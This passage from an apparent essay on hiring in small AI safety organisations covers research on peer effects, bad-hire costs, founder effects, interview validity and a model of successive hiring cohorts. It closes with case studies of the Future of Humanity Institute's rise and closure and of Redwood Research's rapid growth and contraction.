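*Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2009) provides good field evidence on how colleagues affect each other's work, using records of how fast cashiers worked at a large supermarket chain. In a 2006 draft, Mas and Moretti explained that, in theory, a fast new colleague might let the others slack off, or might spur them on through social pressure or by showing them a better way to work.

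The cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see the colleague without being seen. This suggests that the cause was social pressure, because cashiers learning by example would have needed to see the colleague. The effect was also stronger between people who often worked the same shifts.

The effect was small, however. The Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009) reports that among 394 cashiers in six stores, adding one very fast worker raised the speed of the whole group by 1%. If one bad colleague slowed the group by the same amount, *d* would be about 0.01, and someone who did only 5% of a normal job would still be better than an empty post.

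That is probably too low for a research team. Each cashier serves a separate queue and can keep working whatever the others do, whereas researchers on a joint project need each other's code and data. Felps and colleagues also expect more harm where people depend on one another. The study doesn't test the effect of a hostile colleague either, since a slow cashier may be pleasant. On the other hand, social pressure may work less well among researchers, because it is hard to see whether someone is making progress just by watching them.

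### The claim that a bad hire costs 30% of first-year pay

Articles about recruitment often state that a bad hire costs 30% of the person's first-year pay, and credit the US Department of Labor. Companies that repeat the claim disagree on what the Department found. Caliper, which sells hiring assessments, puts the cost at "at least 30%" of first-year earnings. The Assessment Company's *The Cost of a Bad Hire (And How to Avoid It!)* gives "up to 30%", rising to 50% for managers. Hireology's *Calculating the Cost of a Bad Hire* says the average cost "can equal" 30%. Hogan Assessments' *4 Reasons Why Bad Hires Cost So Much* says, with a footnote, that such employees "usually" cost at least 30%.

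A minimum, a maximum and an average can't all be the same finding. Most likely, these companies, which all sell products or services for hiring, copied the number from one another or from a common source. A Department of Labor study with this result may exist, but it isn't easy to trace, and the figure is unsupported until someone produces it.

Cost figures from employer surveys can be traced to a source, but they are mostly guesses. In a survey by the jobs website CareerBuilder, employers who had recently made a bad hire put the cost at nearly $17,000 on average, according to Security Magazine's *More Than 1 in 4 Employers Do Not Conduct Background Checks* (2016). In an earlier CareerBuilder survey, a quarter of employers thought a bad hire could cost $50,000 or more. Recruiting News Network's *What does it cost an employer when they make a bad hire* (2025) calls the headline averages "mostly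 useless".

A fixed share of pay would be a poor estimate of what a bad hire costs, even with a good study behind it. It would be the same for a team of five as for an organisation of 100, and it ignores how closely people work together. Employers seem to worry more about the effect on other staff than about money. The recruitment firm Robert Half asked more than 2,100 finance chiefs about bad hires, and 39% were most concerned about morale, 34% about productivity and 25% about money, according to SHRM, an American association of personnel managers.

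### Costs that the example leaves out

The example includes only the lost output of the bad hire and four colleagues, not the time managers spend on warnings, complaints and checking the person's work. In a team of five, the manager is probably also one of the main researchers. If the manager loses one day a week (20%) instead of 10%, the team's total loss rises from 28% to 30%.

The team would lose far more if a good colleague left. If one of the four leaves and the post stays empty, three people remain, working at 90%, and the team's loss rises to 46%. In the organisation of 100, the loss is still only 2.3%. Felps and colleagues point out that the best staff are often the most likely to go, because they can most easily find other jobs. They cite interviews in which 12% of people who had been treated rudely at work said they had quit over it. Felps later worked on a 2009 study of "turnover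 contagion", which linked people's decisions to quit to their colleagues' job searches, so one departure may lead to others.

In government, a bad hire is also likely to stay longer. Civil servants usually have more protection against dismissal than the staff of a small nonprofit, and managers must document poor performance and follow a set procedure. In the example, each extra year leaves the team another 1.4 units worse off than if a good person held the post. A government unit often can't hire a replacement in the meantime, because the bad hire occupies the post and draws the salary.

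A bad hire may harm an AI safety organisation in ways that have no equivalent in a shop or a call centre. For example, a government unit that tests unreleased AI models depends on companies trusting it with confidential access, and one leak could end that trust. Housman and Minor's focus on serious misconduct is therefore relevant here, although their dollar figures are not.

### When an empty post costs more

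None of this means that a new organisation should keep searching until it is sure. Suppose a longer search would cut the chance of a bad hire from 20% to 10%. Using the earlier numbers, a bad hire costs 1.4 units a year compared with a good one, and an empty post costs 1 unit a year. If a bad hire would stay for *T* years before a good replacement took over, the extra search is worth at most

$$m = 1.4 \times (0.20 - 0.10) \times T$$

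years of an empty post.

| Time until the bad hire is gone | Longest extra search worth making |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 2 weeks |
| 1 year | about 7 weeks |
| 3 years | about 5 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, but going by them, an organisation that can let people go quickly should probably hire fairly quickly too, while one that can't has good reason to take longer. The calculation also assumes that a longer search halves the risk, which depends on how well interviewers can tell good candidates from bad ones. If they can't, more months of interviewing will only leave the post empty for longer.

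There may also be nobody else who can cover an empty post, like the scientific adviser's post that the EU AI Office left unfilled. The lasting losses in the early-joiner study suggest that missing out on the right early hire could do a lot of harm too. That mistake is harder to notice than a bad hire, because the team never sees what the rejected candidate would have done.

The advice to worry more about toxic workers than about stars fits research less well than service work. Even the fastest cashier can serve only so many customers, which limits the value of a top-1% worker. In research, one person's idea can occupy a whole group for years, so the gain from an exceptional hire may be many times the gain from an average one. A group that rejects every candidate who carries some risk will probably turn away some of the best ones.

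Brilliance is no reason to put up with a bully in a team of five, where everyone is a close colleague and the bully may drive out the next good researcher. But many other risks with a research candidate, such as an unusual background or an unproven idea, do little harm to colleagues if the hire doesn't work out.

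## How the first interviewers set the hiring bar

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes from the people in it, who tend to bring in more people like themselves. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply where they expect to fit in, the organisation chooses applicants who suit it, and recruits leave if they turn out not to fit. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, explain that repeating this cycle should make the staff more and more alike.

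Suppose a five-person AI safety group wants a sixth researcher. The current staff partly determine who applies, since candidates have little else to judge a group by when it has no track record, and referrals depend on whom the staff know. Two or three of the five then interview candidates, and their votes set the hiring bar in practice, whatever standard the advertisement stated. The person they choose may decline the offer after meeting the team, or may accept, dislike the place and leave before having any say in later hires.

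### Evidence for the model

Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that their personalities differed from one organisation to another. This is weaker support than it sounds, because organisations can differ clearly on average while the people inside each one still vary a great deal (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018, *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*). A single survey also can't show whether staff became more alike over time.

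Oh and colleagues followed staff over several waves of data and measured the three stages separately. They found that selection did the most to make people within an organisation alike, while attraction did the most to make organisations differ from one another. Attraction therefore matters more for a founder effect, since selection could make the staff within each AI safety group alike without making any group different from the others.

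The evidence on attraction is mixed. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) showed students two videotaped recruitment interviews, one with a firm that rewarded individual performance and one with a firm that rewarded collective effort. Each student then chose between imaginary job offers from the two firms. The students who chose one firm differed from those who chose the other on only one of 14 personality measures, need for achievement. Applicants to AI safety groups may sort themselves more thoroughly, since they have often read a group's work for years.

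These studies measured personality, so they don't show that competent staff attract competent applicants. Eight years after Schneider proposed the model, there was still only indirect evidence that founders have long-term effects through this cycle.

### Interviewers who use themselves as the yardstick

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Rivera interviewed 120 people who took part in hiring at elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, and spent nine months in the recruiting department of one firm. More than half of the interviewees said "fit" was their most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. They mostly used the word to mean shared hobbies, background and manner. About four-fifths used some version of an airport test, asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded with the candidate.

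Interviewers also judged ability by their own history. Those with high grades gave grades more weight than those with poor grades did. One former college athlete ranked two athletes above candidates with better grades and relevant work experience. Many did this deliberately, reasoning that people like them would probably succeed in the job as they had.

The format of the interview seems to have affected how much fit mattered. In law firms, where interviews were informal conversations, 75% of interviewers put fit first. In banks, which added some basic questions about finance, 65% did. In consulting, where candidates had to work through a business problem, 40% did. Consultants had the most teamwork and client contact of the three groups, so a lesser need for social skills doesn't explain the lower figure.

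Rivera could not sit in on the interviews and didn't measure how well the recruits later performed, so we can't learn from the study how much this preference hurt the firms. The interviewers chose among graduates of a few prestigious universities, whom the firms had already screened for grades. An AI safety group gets a more mixed set of applicants and has more reason to assess skill. But its staff also work long hours together and care about the same cause, and they could easily mistake a candidate who talks about AI risk as they do for one who thinks well about it.

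### Referrals

Even before any interview, a referral can bring in a candidate who is like the existing staff. Personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology show that referred applicants were more likely than others to get an offer and to accept it, although their measured skills were similar. Once hired, they were about as productive as other recruits on most measures, but they had fewer accidents in trucking, produced more patents in high technology and were much less likely to quit.

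The patent evidence is encouraging for a research group. Staff may know things about a former colleague's work that no interview would reveal. Another possible explanation is that inventive people know each other, in which case a team of mediocre researchers shouldn't expect the same benefit from its referrals.

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes at random in a grocery chain, which makes cause and effect clearer. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. The programmes reduced staff departures by 15%. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the reduction came from workers who had joined without a referral. The most likely explanation is that staff value being involved in hiring. A small team might therefore benefit from involving everyone in recruitment, even if it hires few of the people they suggest.

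Formal competitions leave government units less room for referrals, though the UK AI Security Institute obtained an exemption.

### A model of successive cohorts

If each cohort of staff chooses the next, a good or bad start might seem likely to persist. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers.

One applicant in five is strong. A strong interviewer judges a candidate correctly 80% of the time, and a weak interviewer 60% of the time. One randomly chosen member of the previous cohort interviews each applicant, and everyone who passes joins. If *s* is the strong share of the previous cohort and *p* the strong share of applicants, the strong share of the new cohort is

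$$s' = \frac{p\,(0.6 + 0.2s)}{p\,(0.6 + 0.2s) + (1-p)(0.4 - 0.2s)}$$

An entirely strong first team sees 100 applicants, of whom 20 are strong. It accepts 16 of the strong applicants and 16 of the 80 weak ones, so 50% of its recruits are strong. An entirely weak team seeing the same applicants accepts 12 of the strong ones and 32 of the weak ones, so 27% of its recruits are strong.

That is a large difference, but it fades by the third cohort, when the figures are 34% and 33%. The strong team hires some weak people, who then interview badly, and the weak team hires some good people by luck, who then interview well.

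Now suppose strong people prefer to work with other strong people, so the share of applicants who are strong rises linearly from 10% when the current cohort is all weak to 40% when it is all strong.

| Cohort | Fixed applicants: strong start | Fixed applicants: weak start | Responsive applicants: strong start | Responsive applicants: weak start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
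| 1 | 50.0% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 33.1% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 31.8% |

After three cohorts the gap is still about 22 points, compared with 1 point when the applicants stay the same. It falls to 5 points after six cohorts, so responsive applicants prolong the effect but don't make it permanent. The two organisations would settle at permanently different levels only if applicants responded far more steeply, with the share of strong applicants rising from about 1% for an all-weak cohort to about 58% for an all-strong one.

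The first staff can also preserve the gap by continuing to interview. If they choose every cohort themselves from the fixed pool, the results stay at 50% and 27%. Once they hand interviewing over to their recruits, the gap falls to 5 points in the next cohort.

Interviewer error therefore doesn't explain a lasting founder effect well. Better explanations are that applicants respond to the existing team and that the first staff keep making the hiring decisions. Training could also make the effect fade more slowly, if new interviewers learn to judge as well as the people who hired them. The model leaves this out because it treats the ability to judge as fixed.

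A change of procedure can matter more than the quality of the first team. If two interviewers must both approve a candidate, and their mistakes are independent, 80% of the all-strong team's first recruits are strong, compared with 36% of the all-weak team's. After three cohorts, if the applicant pool stays the same, the figures are 68% and 58%. The organisation that began with a weak team is then well ahead of one that began with a strong team but relied on single interviewers. However, two strong interviewers together reject 36% of strong applicants, while one rejects 20%. The benefit also shrinks if both interviewers favour candidates for the same wrong reasons, which Rivera's evidence suggests may often happen.

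### How well selection methods predict performance

Researchers judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare validity estimates from their 2022 re-analysis with those in Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary. Most of the new estimates are lower, some by a lot.

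The main reason is a statistical correction. Employers can see job performance only for the people they hired. If they hired on test scores, their staff's scores fall in a narrow range, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, and they usually based the size of the adjustment on studies that had tested applicants and followed them into the job. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the firms had mostly chosen on other grounds, so these studies needed little adjustment. Applying the same large correction to all the studies inflated the results.

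The last column below converts the new estimates into the share of recruits who would be among the best fifth of performers if an employer hired the highest-scoring fifth of applicants. This assumes that scores and performance follow a bell curve. Picking at random would give 20%.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Recruits from the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 39% |
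| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 38% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 35% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 34% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 28% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 23% |

In a structured interview, the interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers on an agreed scale. An unstructured interview is a free-form conversation. A work sample is a piece of the job, such as debugging an experiment. For ability tests, even 0.31 may be too high, because a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century gives 0.23, which would be about 30% in the last column.

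None of these methods does as well, on average, as the strong interviewers in the cohort model. The two kinds of interview differ by 11 points, about half the gap between the model's strong and weak first teams, so real first teams that differ only in how they interview would probably differ less than the model's teams, and for a shorter time.

The validity of structured interviews also varies widely between settings. Sackett and colleagues put the average at 0.42, "plus or minus .24" for the middle 80% of settings. Part of this variation probably comes from how carefully employers design their questions, and a badly designed structured interview could predict job performance no better than an ordinary chat.

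### What a team of five can run

A structured interview suits a very small team. The staff have to agree on what the job involves, write perhaps six questions, and decide beforehand what good and bad answers would contain, which could take a day or two. The main difficulty comes later, because structured interviews are hard to use on hundreds of applicants.

Research groups can also use work samples, since they have plenty of real tasks to draw on. A candidate might get a flawed experiment and two hours to find out what is wrong with it. Work samples only suit people who already have the skills, so a group that plans to train its recruits would learn less from them. Job knowledge tests have the same drawback, and someone has to write and check the questions.

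Ability tests are cheap and available off the shelf, but Sackett and colleagues found that they add little to a good set of other methods. The six methods they combined had a validity of 0.61 together, which fell only to 0.56 without the ability test. Ability tests also have the largest average score gap between white and Black candidates of the methods they reviewed. They may still be worth considering for posts with long and expensive training, since ability predicts learning better than it predicts overall job performance.

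A new organisation can't use some other methods. Biographical questionnaires scored by statistical analysis have a validity of 0.38, but developing them takes large samples. Assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several exercises, would probably take up the whole team.

A small team can't find out from its own record whether its interviews work. Suppose it has hired ten people and finds a correlation of 0.42 between their interview scores and their performance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The team would do better to adopt a method with good evidence from elsewhere than to trust its impression that its interviews have gone well so far.

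### Advice from people in AI safety

A staff member at SaferAI, a group that models the risks of AI, urged colleagues to stop waiting for applications and look for candidates themselves. Staff should go through their own networks, ask training programmes such as MATS for shortlists, and keep a database of people they might want later. When asking for names, they should describe a specific skill, because asking who is excellent in general gets worse answers. They should also ask each impressive person to name the best person they know, then ask that person the same question.

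Much of this advice comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Adam Ward, who runs recruitment at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Altman says founders should spend between a third and half of their time on hiring. In a team of five with two founders, that is 13 to 20% of the team's total working time. The SaferAI staff member reports that asking each contact for another name has worked well and led to many calls, but doesn't say how many hires came from it or how those people turned out.

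Ward suggests that a hiring manager might meet a strong prospect three or four times before the person formally becomes a candidate. This may conflict with structured interviewing, because the manager will already have formed an opinion and spent hours persuading the candidate to join. Someone who has never met the candidate should probably score the interview and the work sample.

*Field-Building and Deep Models* presents a broader disagreement as a conversation between two invented characters, Ben and Albert. Ben says that the first 10 to 20 hires determine whether an organisation succeeds, an idea he credits to Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. He argues that founders doing something new base thousands of decisions on a detailed view that few outsiders share, so a co-founder must share at least 90% of it. Even a web designer, he says, needs to understand the goals well enough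 to picture the site's users. Albert worries that people concerned with catastrophic risks from AI are too inclined to hire people like themselves, and thinks that outside experts could work out many of the key ideas on their own.

Neither character offers data. In the early-joiner study, losing one early joiner made a firm only slightly more likely to close, a much smaller effect than "make or break" suggests for a single hire. But hiring the wrong person isn't the same as losing the right one, and ten poor choices could do far more damage than one.

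Ben's argument makes a more convincing case for hiring people with a shared understanding than for hiring similar people. He concedes that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, particularly want colleagues who understand their ideas and still disagree. A structured interview could test for this by asking every candidate to explain the group's research plan and then make the best case against it. This would give a fair chance to outsiders who do both well and a low score to anyone who fits in socially but can't explain the plan.

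### The cost of hiring from a known circle

A team that hires only people it knows excludes most of the candidates it could choose from. Suppose it can pick from five acquaintances or advertise and get 50 applicants of the same average quality. With a structured interview of validity 0.42, the top scorer among the 50 would on average perform 0.94 standard deviations better than a typical applicant. To do as well with the five acquaintances, the team would have to judge them with a validity of 0.81, about twice that of the interview.

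Staff who have worked with someone know more than an interview would tell them, and 0.6 might be a generous guess at how well they can judge. At 0.6, the acquaintance they rate highest would be 0.70 standard deviations above average. Hiring an acquaintance could still be the better choice if acquaintances were about 0.25 standard deviations better than applicants to begin with. That is plausible when a well-connected team needs a rare specialist, but much less so when a team of researchers needs an operations manager, because they are no more likely than anyone else to know one. Advertising also takes time, since two interviewers who each spend an hour on each of 50 people use 100 hours in total. A short work sample at the start could cut that sharply.

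The other disadvantage is a narrower range of views. Jackson and Chung report that more varied workforces can have more conflict, weaker cohesion and higher turnover, but that researchers have also linked variety to more innovation and better strategic decisions. A team of five will notice the conflict within weeks but may never know which ideas it missed. Rivera told Kellogg Insight that hiring for fit can improve retention and productivity when employers do it well, but that most end up with "a copy of your existing employees". Schneider went further, warning, in Bretz and colleagues' summary, that an organisation of similar people becomes less able to respond to change, then stagnates and eventually declines.

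For an AI safety group, the danger is that everyone shares the same mistaken assumption about how AI will develop or which research will help. One commenter on *Field-Building and Deep Models* suggested that a field could tolerate uniform teams as long as the teams differed from one another. That might work in a field with hundreds of independent groups, but it is riskier in AI safety, where groups that share funders and training programmes are likely to share blind spots too.

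## Two research organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute and Redwood Research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the ways it might die out. One of his earliest hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, both men already belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits.

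Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started 16 years after the Future of Humanity Institute, with far more money. It grew to about 20 people within a year, shrank to two and then recovered. The institute closed after 19 years. People from both have spoken frankly about their mistakes, which makes it easier to examine how much the first staff influenced what followed.

### The institute's first researchers

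James Martin funded a few people for three years through the university's Martin School. Bostrom told Asterisk that he wanted "brainpower especially", and people who could work on questions with no settled method.

Bostrom did not have full control over hiring, though. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that appointment panels included outside members of the faculty, and that some recruits had to produce work that other academics could follow. In its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

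Sandberg wrote this final report with help from former colleagues, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In his account, researchers looked for important questions that other academics had neglected, even if the questions sounded odd. Most meetings were for discussing ideas, and very few were for planning. The institute tolerated eccentrics, cared little about credentials, and tried to keep the university's bureaucracy away from its researchers. From early on, staff regularly discussed which questions deserved their time.

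At first, researchers had limited freedom to choose their topics. The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Staff produced what they had promised and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. They also did some less relevant research only because it brought in funding.

The Future of Humanity Institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books published from November 2005 to July 2007. If Bostrom and three researchers had written all of it, each would have averaged about six journal papers a year, so unsalaried associates probably wrote some of it. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's own purpose.

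The freedom to change direction mattered more later. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to human existence, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Under a stricter research plan, he might have had to keep to the original outline. Meanwhile the institute wound down its work on enhancement, held its first AI conference in 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It also helped start other organisations. Its administrator became the first executive director of a sister centre at Cambridge, and a group blog it launched in 2006 led to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk.

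The university's rules made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so the institute gave new staff contracts of two or three years. It offered extensions to roughly 30% of them. Renewal was in effect a second hiring decision, with a much stricter standard. Bostrom could take a chance on an unusual candidate because the contract would expire if the hire turned out to be a mistake.

It was still a slow and expensive way to try out a hire. In the earlier example, where a longer search halves the risk of a bad hire, a mistake lasting two and a half years would justify about four extra months of searching. Sandberg thinks short contracts also discouraged careerists. They probably discouraged some good researchers with children or a mortgage too.

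### Whose habits were they?

The survival of the institute's early habits is weak evidence of a founder effect, because Bostrom ran it from beginning to end and Sandberg was still there to write its final report. If the institute renewed 30% of contracts each time, only about one recruit in eleven would have stayed for a third contract. Most of the staff in 2018 were not there when the institute had four people, but they could still learn its habits directly from Bostrom and Sandberg, who were two of those four.

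Sandberg's influence is clearest in the institute's choice of topics. In 2007 the institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human brain in software, and in 2008 he and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it. The institute might never have taken up the topic with someone else in Sandberg's post. The turn to AI owed more to Bostrom's book, so it would probably have happened even with different early hires.

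The first donor also deserves much of the credit. Sandberg says the most surprising thing about the institute is that it ever started, because academic funders prefer established topics that clearly belong to one discipline. The Martin School provided about 60% of its funding up to 2016, and Martin himself promoted the institute on his visits to Oxford.

Sandberg quotes an unnamed member who thinks nobody could recreate the institute by copying its structure, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. This is plausible but hard to test. The same member says the culture has spread into wider networks, but Sandberg notes that many of the organisations the institute seeded are not much like it. If the culture had passed intact to people who never worked with Bostrom, more of those organisations should resemble the institute.

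### The hiring freeze and the closure

By 2018 the institute was no longer short of money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and another £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which hosted the institute, and about three times what the Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors had together given up to 2016. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

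A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty, which had little administrative capacity to hire people and later froze hiring. One of the institute's administrators jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into an account the institute could use after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes per email, one Oxford is about 26 hours.

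In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. Leading researchers and many junior ones left over the next few years, and from 2022 the institute could not update its website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

This account comes from people who lost their institute, and Sandberg does not give the faculty's reasons. One may be that a philosophy faculty had become responsible for people working on pandemics and machine learning, whose research it could not easily judge. The faculty was also short of administrators, and may have wanted to stop new grants and hiring because each brought more paperwork. But that shortage does not fully explain a freeze that lasted from 2020 until the institute closed, since a grant of £13.3 million could presumably have paid for a few more administrators.

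Sandberg also admits several mistakes that support the faculty's case. The institute neglected university politics, and several times it misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. As it grew, it was too slow to replace an informal structure that had suited a handful of people. In a tribute to the institute's administrators, Bostrom compares them favourably with "typical university administrators". That opinion would not have helped relations with the faculty if people there sensed it.

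Other parts of Oxford may have had a higher opinion of the institute. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* calls it "world-renowned", though the school may have written that before the dispute.

The institute's largest team, its AI governance programme, began in 2017, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and then had great success, while the institute shrank. The team kept its subject but changed its host, which suggests that the university did more to cause the institute's decline than the institute's own people or habits did. The comparison is imperfect because the team had its own leader and may have organised itself better than the rest of the institute.

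If one of the first few staff had known how Oxford worked and enjoyed dealing with it, the institute could have had allies in the faculty by 2020. That person would have had little power over the university's employment rules, but might have prevented some of the misunderstandings. Sandberg now advises finding such people.

### Redwood's fast start

Redwood began in mid-2021, when Buck Shlegeris and several colleagues dropped another project and turned to experimental research on AI safety. It first trained AI models to avoid one kind of harmful text, then studied models' inner workings, and now researches ways to use models safely even if they are working against their developers.

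Redwood's first team was small and had little experience in machine-learning research. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, had a doctorate in physics and had published some machine-learning papers. Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had been a software engineer and spent two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The most experienced machine-learning researcher had worked at OpenAI for four years.

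Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. Well-known people in AI safety also endorsed it publicly. This is an example of the reputation route, but the founders' reputations mattered more than those of the early hires.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a mid-2025 conversation with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalls a plan to double the technical staff every six months. Two years of this would have turned six people into 96, but the actual numbers were quite different.

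| Date | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 staff |
| January 2022 | about twice as many |
| Mid-2022 | 20, including interns |
| March 2023 | 10 researchers, including people on trial |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time staff |
| Later low point | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 12 full-time staff |

Some of the 20 were temporary and left when their terms ended. Others left after Redwood's leaders lost confidence in the research those people had joined to do. Shlegeris describes many of the departures as a mixture of staff wanting to leave and him wanting them to leave. Something similar happened at the Stanford firms that changed their employment blueprints. For a time the leaders also considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, so they could not promise anyone a secure job.

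The plan to grow owed a lot to conditions at the time. Shlegeris remembers plentiful funding, talented people entering the field, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX near the height of its success. FTX's charitable fund later awarded Redwood $6.6 million, but the money never arrived. Almost any AI safety group founded in 2021 would have been tempted to expand. But the ambition did not outlast those conditions, so it was not an imprint either.

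### The critique of March 2023

In March 2023 anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They said Redwood recruited almost entirely from this movement. They had shown Redwood a draft and made some corrections. Much of their evidence came from conversations with unnamed current and former staff, so outsiders cannot check it.

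Their first complaint was that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers. They thought more experienced people could have prevented at least two abrupt changes of research direction, each of which led to several staff losing their jobs. They also said Redwood had dismissed some of its more experienced researchers.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the whole field was short of senior researchers, so Redwood could not simply decide to hire some. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, rated Shlegeris above most people with doctorates in machine learning, but below them at experiments. Some of the critics then revised their opinion of Shlegeris.

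Steinhardt also defended the first project, which the critics had called predictably unsuccessful. He argued that anyone can say that about an ambitious project after it fails, and that people had said it in advance about some of his own successful work. But he thought Redwood should have noticed within a month or two that its approach was not working. It took several months, and the team lost a few weeks to a problem already familiar in the research literature. Steinhardt's defence of Redwood's choice of problem is therefore consistent with the critics' point about experience.

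The critics also thought that Redwood had produced too little for its money. By their count it had received about $21 million, a third of it for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for itself and other organisations. They said its funding was 3.5 times that of an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. That ratio seems to include the office money. Without it, Redwood had roughly $7 million a year, or 2.3 times the centre's funding.

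Pay explains part of the remaining gap. A junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while a doctoral student in the area earned $40,000 to $50,000. The critics also acknowledged that much of Redwood's research was unpublished, which made its output hard to judge. Some had seen part of the unpublished research and thought it generally weaker than the published work.

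The complaints about working conditions were more serious. The critics said Redwood had dismissed several people, sometimes with little warning, after a personal setback or conflict made them temporarily less productive. Work trials had lasted up to four months. The critics also knew of at least four people who had left, considered leaving or turned down work because of the culture and the lack of diversity, mainly the shortage of women.

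One former employee replied that their experience had been awful for much the same reasons. A woman whose group used Constellation wrote that she felt very comfortable there and had found Redwood's training programme excellent. Five people then working for her group, two of them on trial, had come to it through Redwood's programmes. Both accounts may well be accurate, since running a good training course takes different skills from managing permanent staff. Redwood privately told the critics that it disagreed with their claim that its leaders did not prioritise culture. The critics had heard that Redwood was introducing two months' notice or feedback before dismissals.

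Thomas replied publicly and accepted much of the criticism. He said Redwood's most important error so far was growing too quickly, which had put stress on managers who had little experience. He rejected the claim that Redwood had started its first project without understanding earlier research. He also said two people from Open Philanthropy had warned him several times about expanding before he knew clearly what research he wanted.

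Open Philanthropy's money made the expansion possible, and the critics pointed to its close personal ties with Redwood, including an Open Philanthropy co-chief executive on Redwood's board. One reader answered that funders often take board seats, and that this is a responsible way to oversee a large grant. Thomas's account suggests that Open Philanthropy provided some oversight but left the decision to him.

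### What Redwood's leaders would do differently

Two years later, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were more critical of Redwood's early research than some of its defenders had been. They thought they had made many mistakes simply because they were not yet very good researchers. Shlegeris wished they had expected to do their first project badly, because they could then have chosen one that took a month, finished it and learned from the whole process.

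He also regretted how Redwood had presented itself. It was competing for recruits with Anthropic, then a new AI company, and he had felt pressure to look strong. Redwood's first account of its first project made the results sound better than they were, and the team later published a correction. Shlegeris now thinks that a reputation for strict honesty would have attracted the sort of people he wanted. If he is right, Redwood may have lost some good early hires by exaggerating.

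His main lesson about staffing is that founders should work out what they want to do and what they are good at before they hire many people. Redwood chose its second line of research partly to use his talent for mathematics, so his view of his own strengths shaped the work of a much larger team. Mathematics turned out not to be the skill that mattered most.

The leaders' later experience also made them prefer small teams. Two or three people took about four months to complete the study that established Redwood's current direction. A follow-up took 16 or 17 months, with people joining and leaving during the project. The follow-up was harder and often had only one full-time researcher, so team size explains only part of the difference.

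Ryan Greenblatt's influence is the easiest to trace among Redwood's early hires. He started in December 2021, about six months after Redwood was founded, and first helped teach a training camp. He later did much of the work behind Redwood's current research, and he was more opposed than Shlegeris to having a large staff. With someone else in his place, Redwood might well have stayed larger for longer or chosen a different subject. Most of the other early hires left before the organisation took its present form.

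Redwood is not yet a clear case of a founder effect. Shlegeris and Greenblatt were both still leading it in mid-2025, so its preference for small projects could simply reflect their continuing control. The departures somewhat support Bryant's idea that losing much of a first team at once should change an organisation's character, but in many cases the change of direction came first and prompted the departures.

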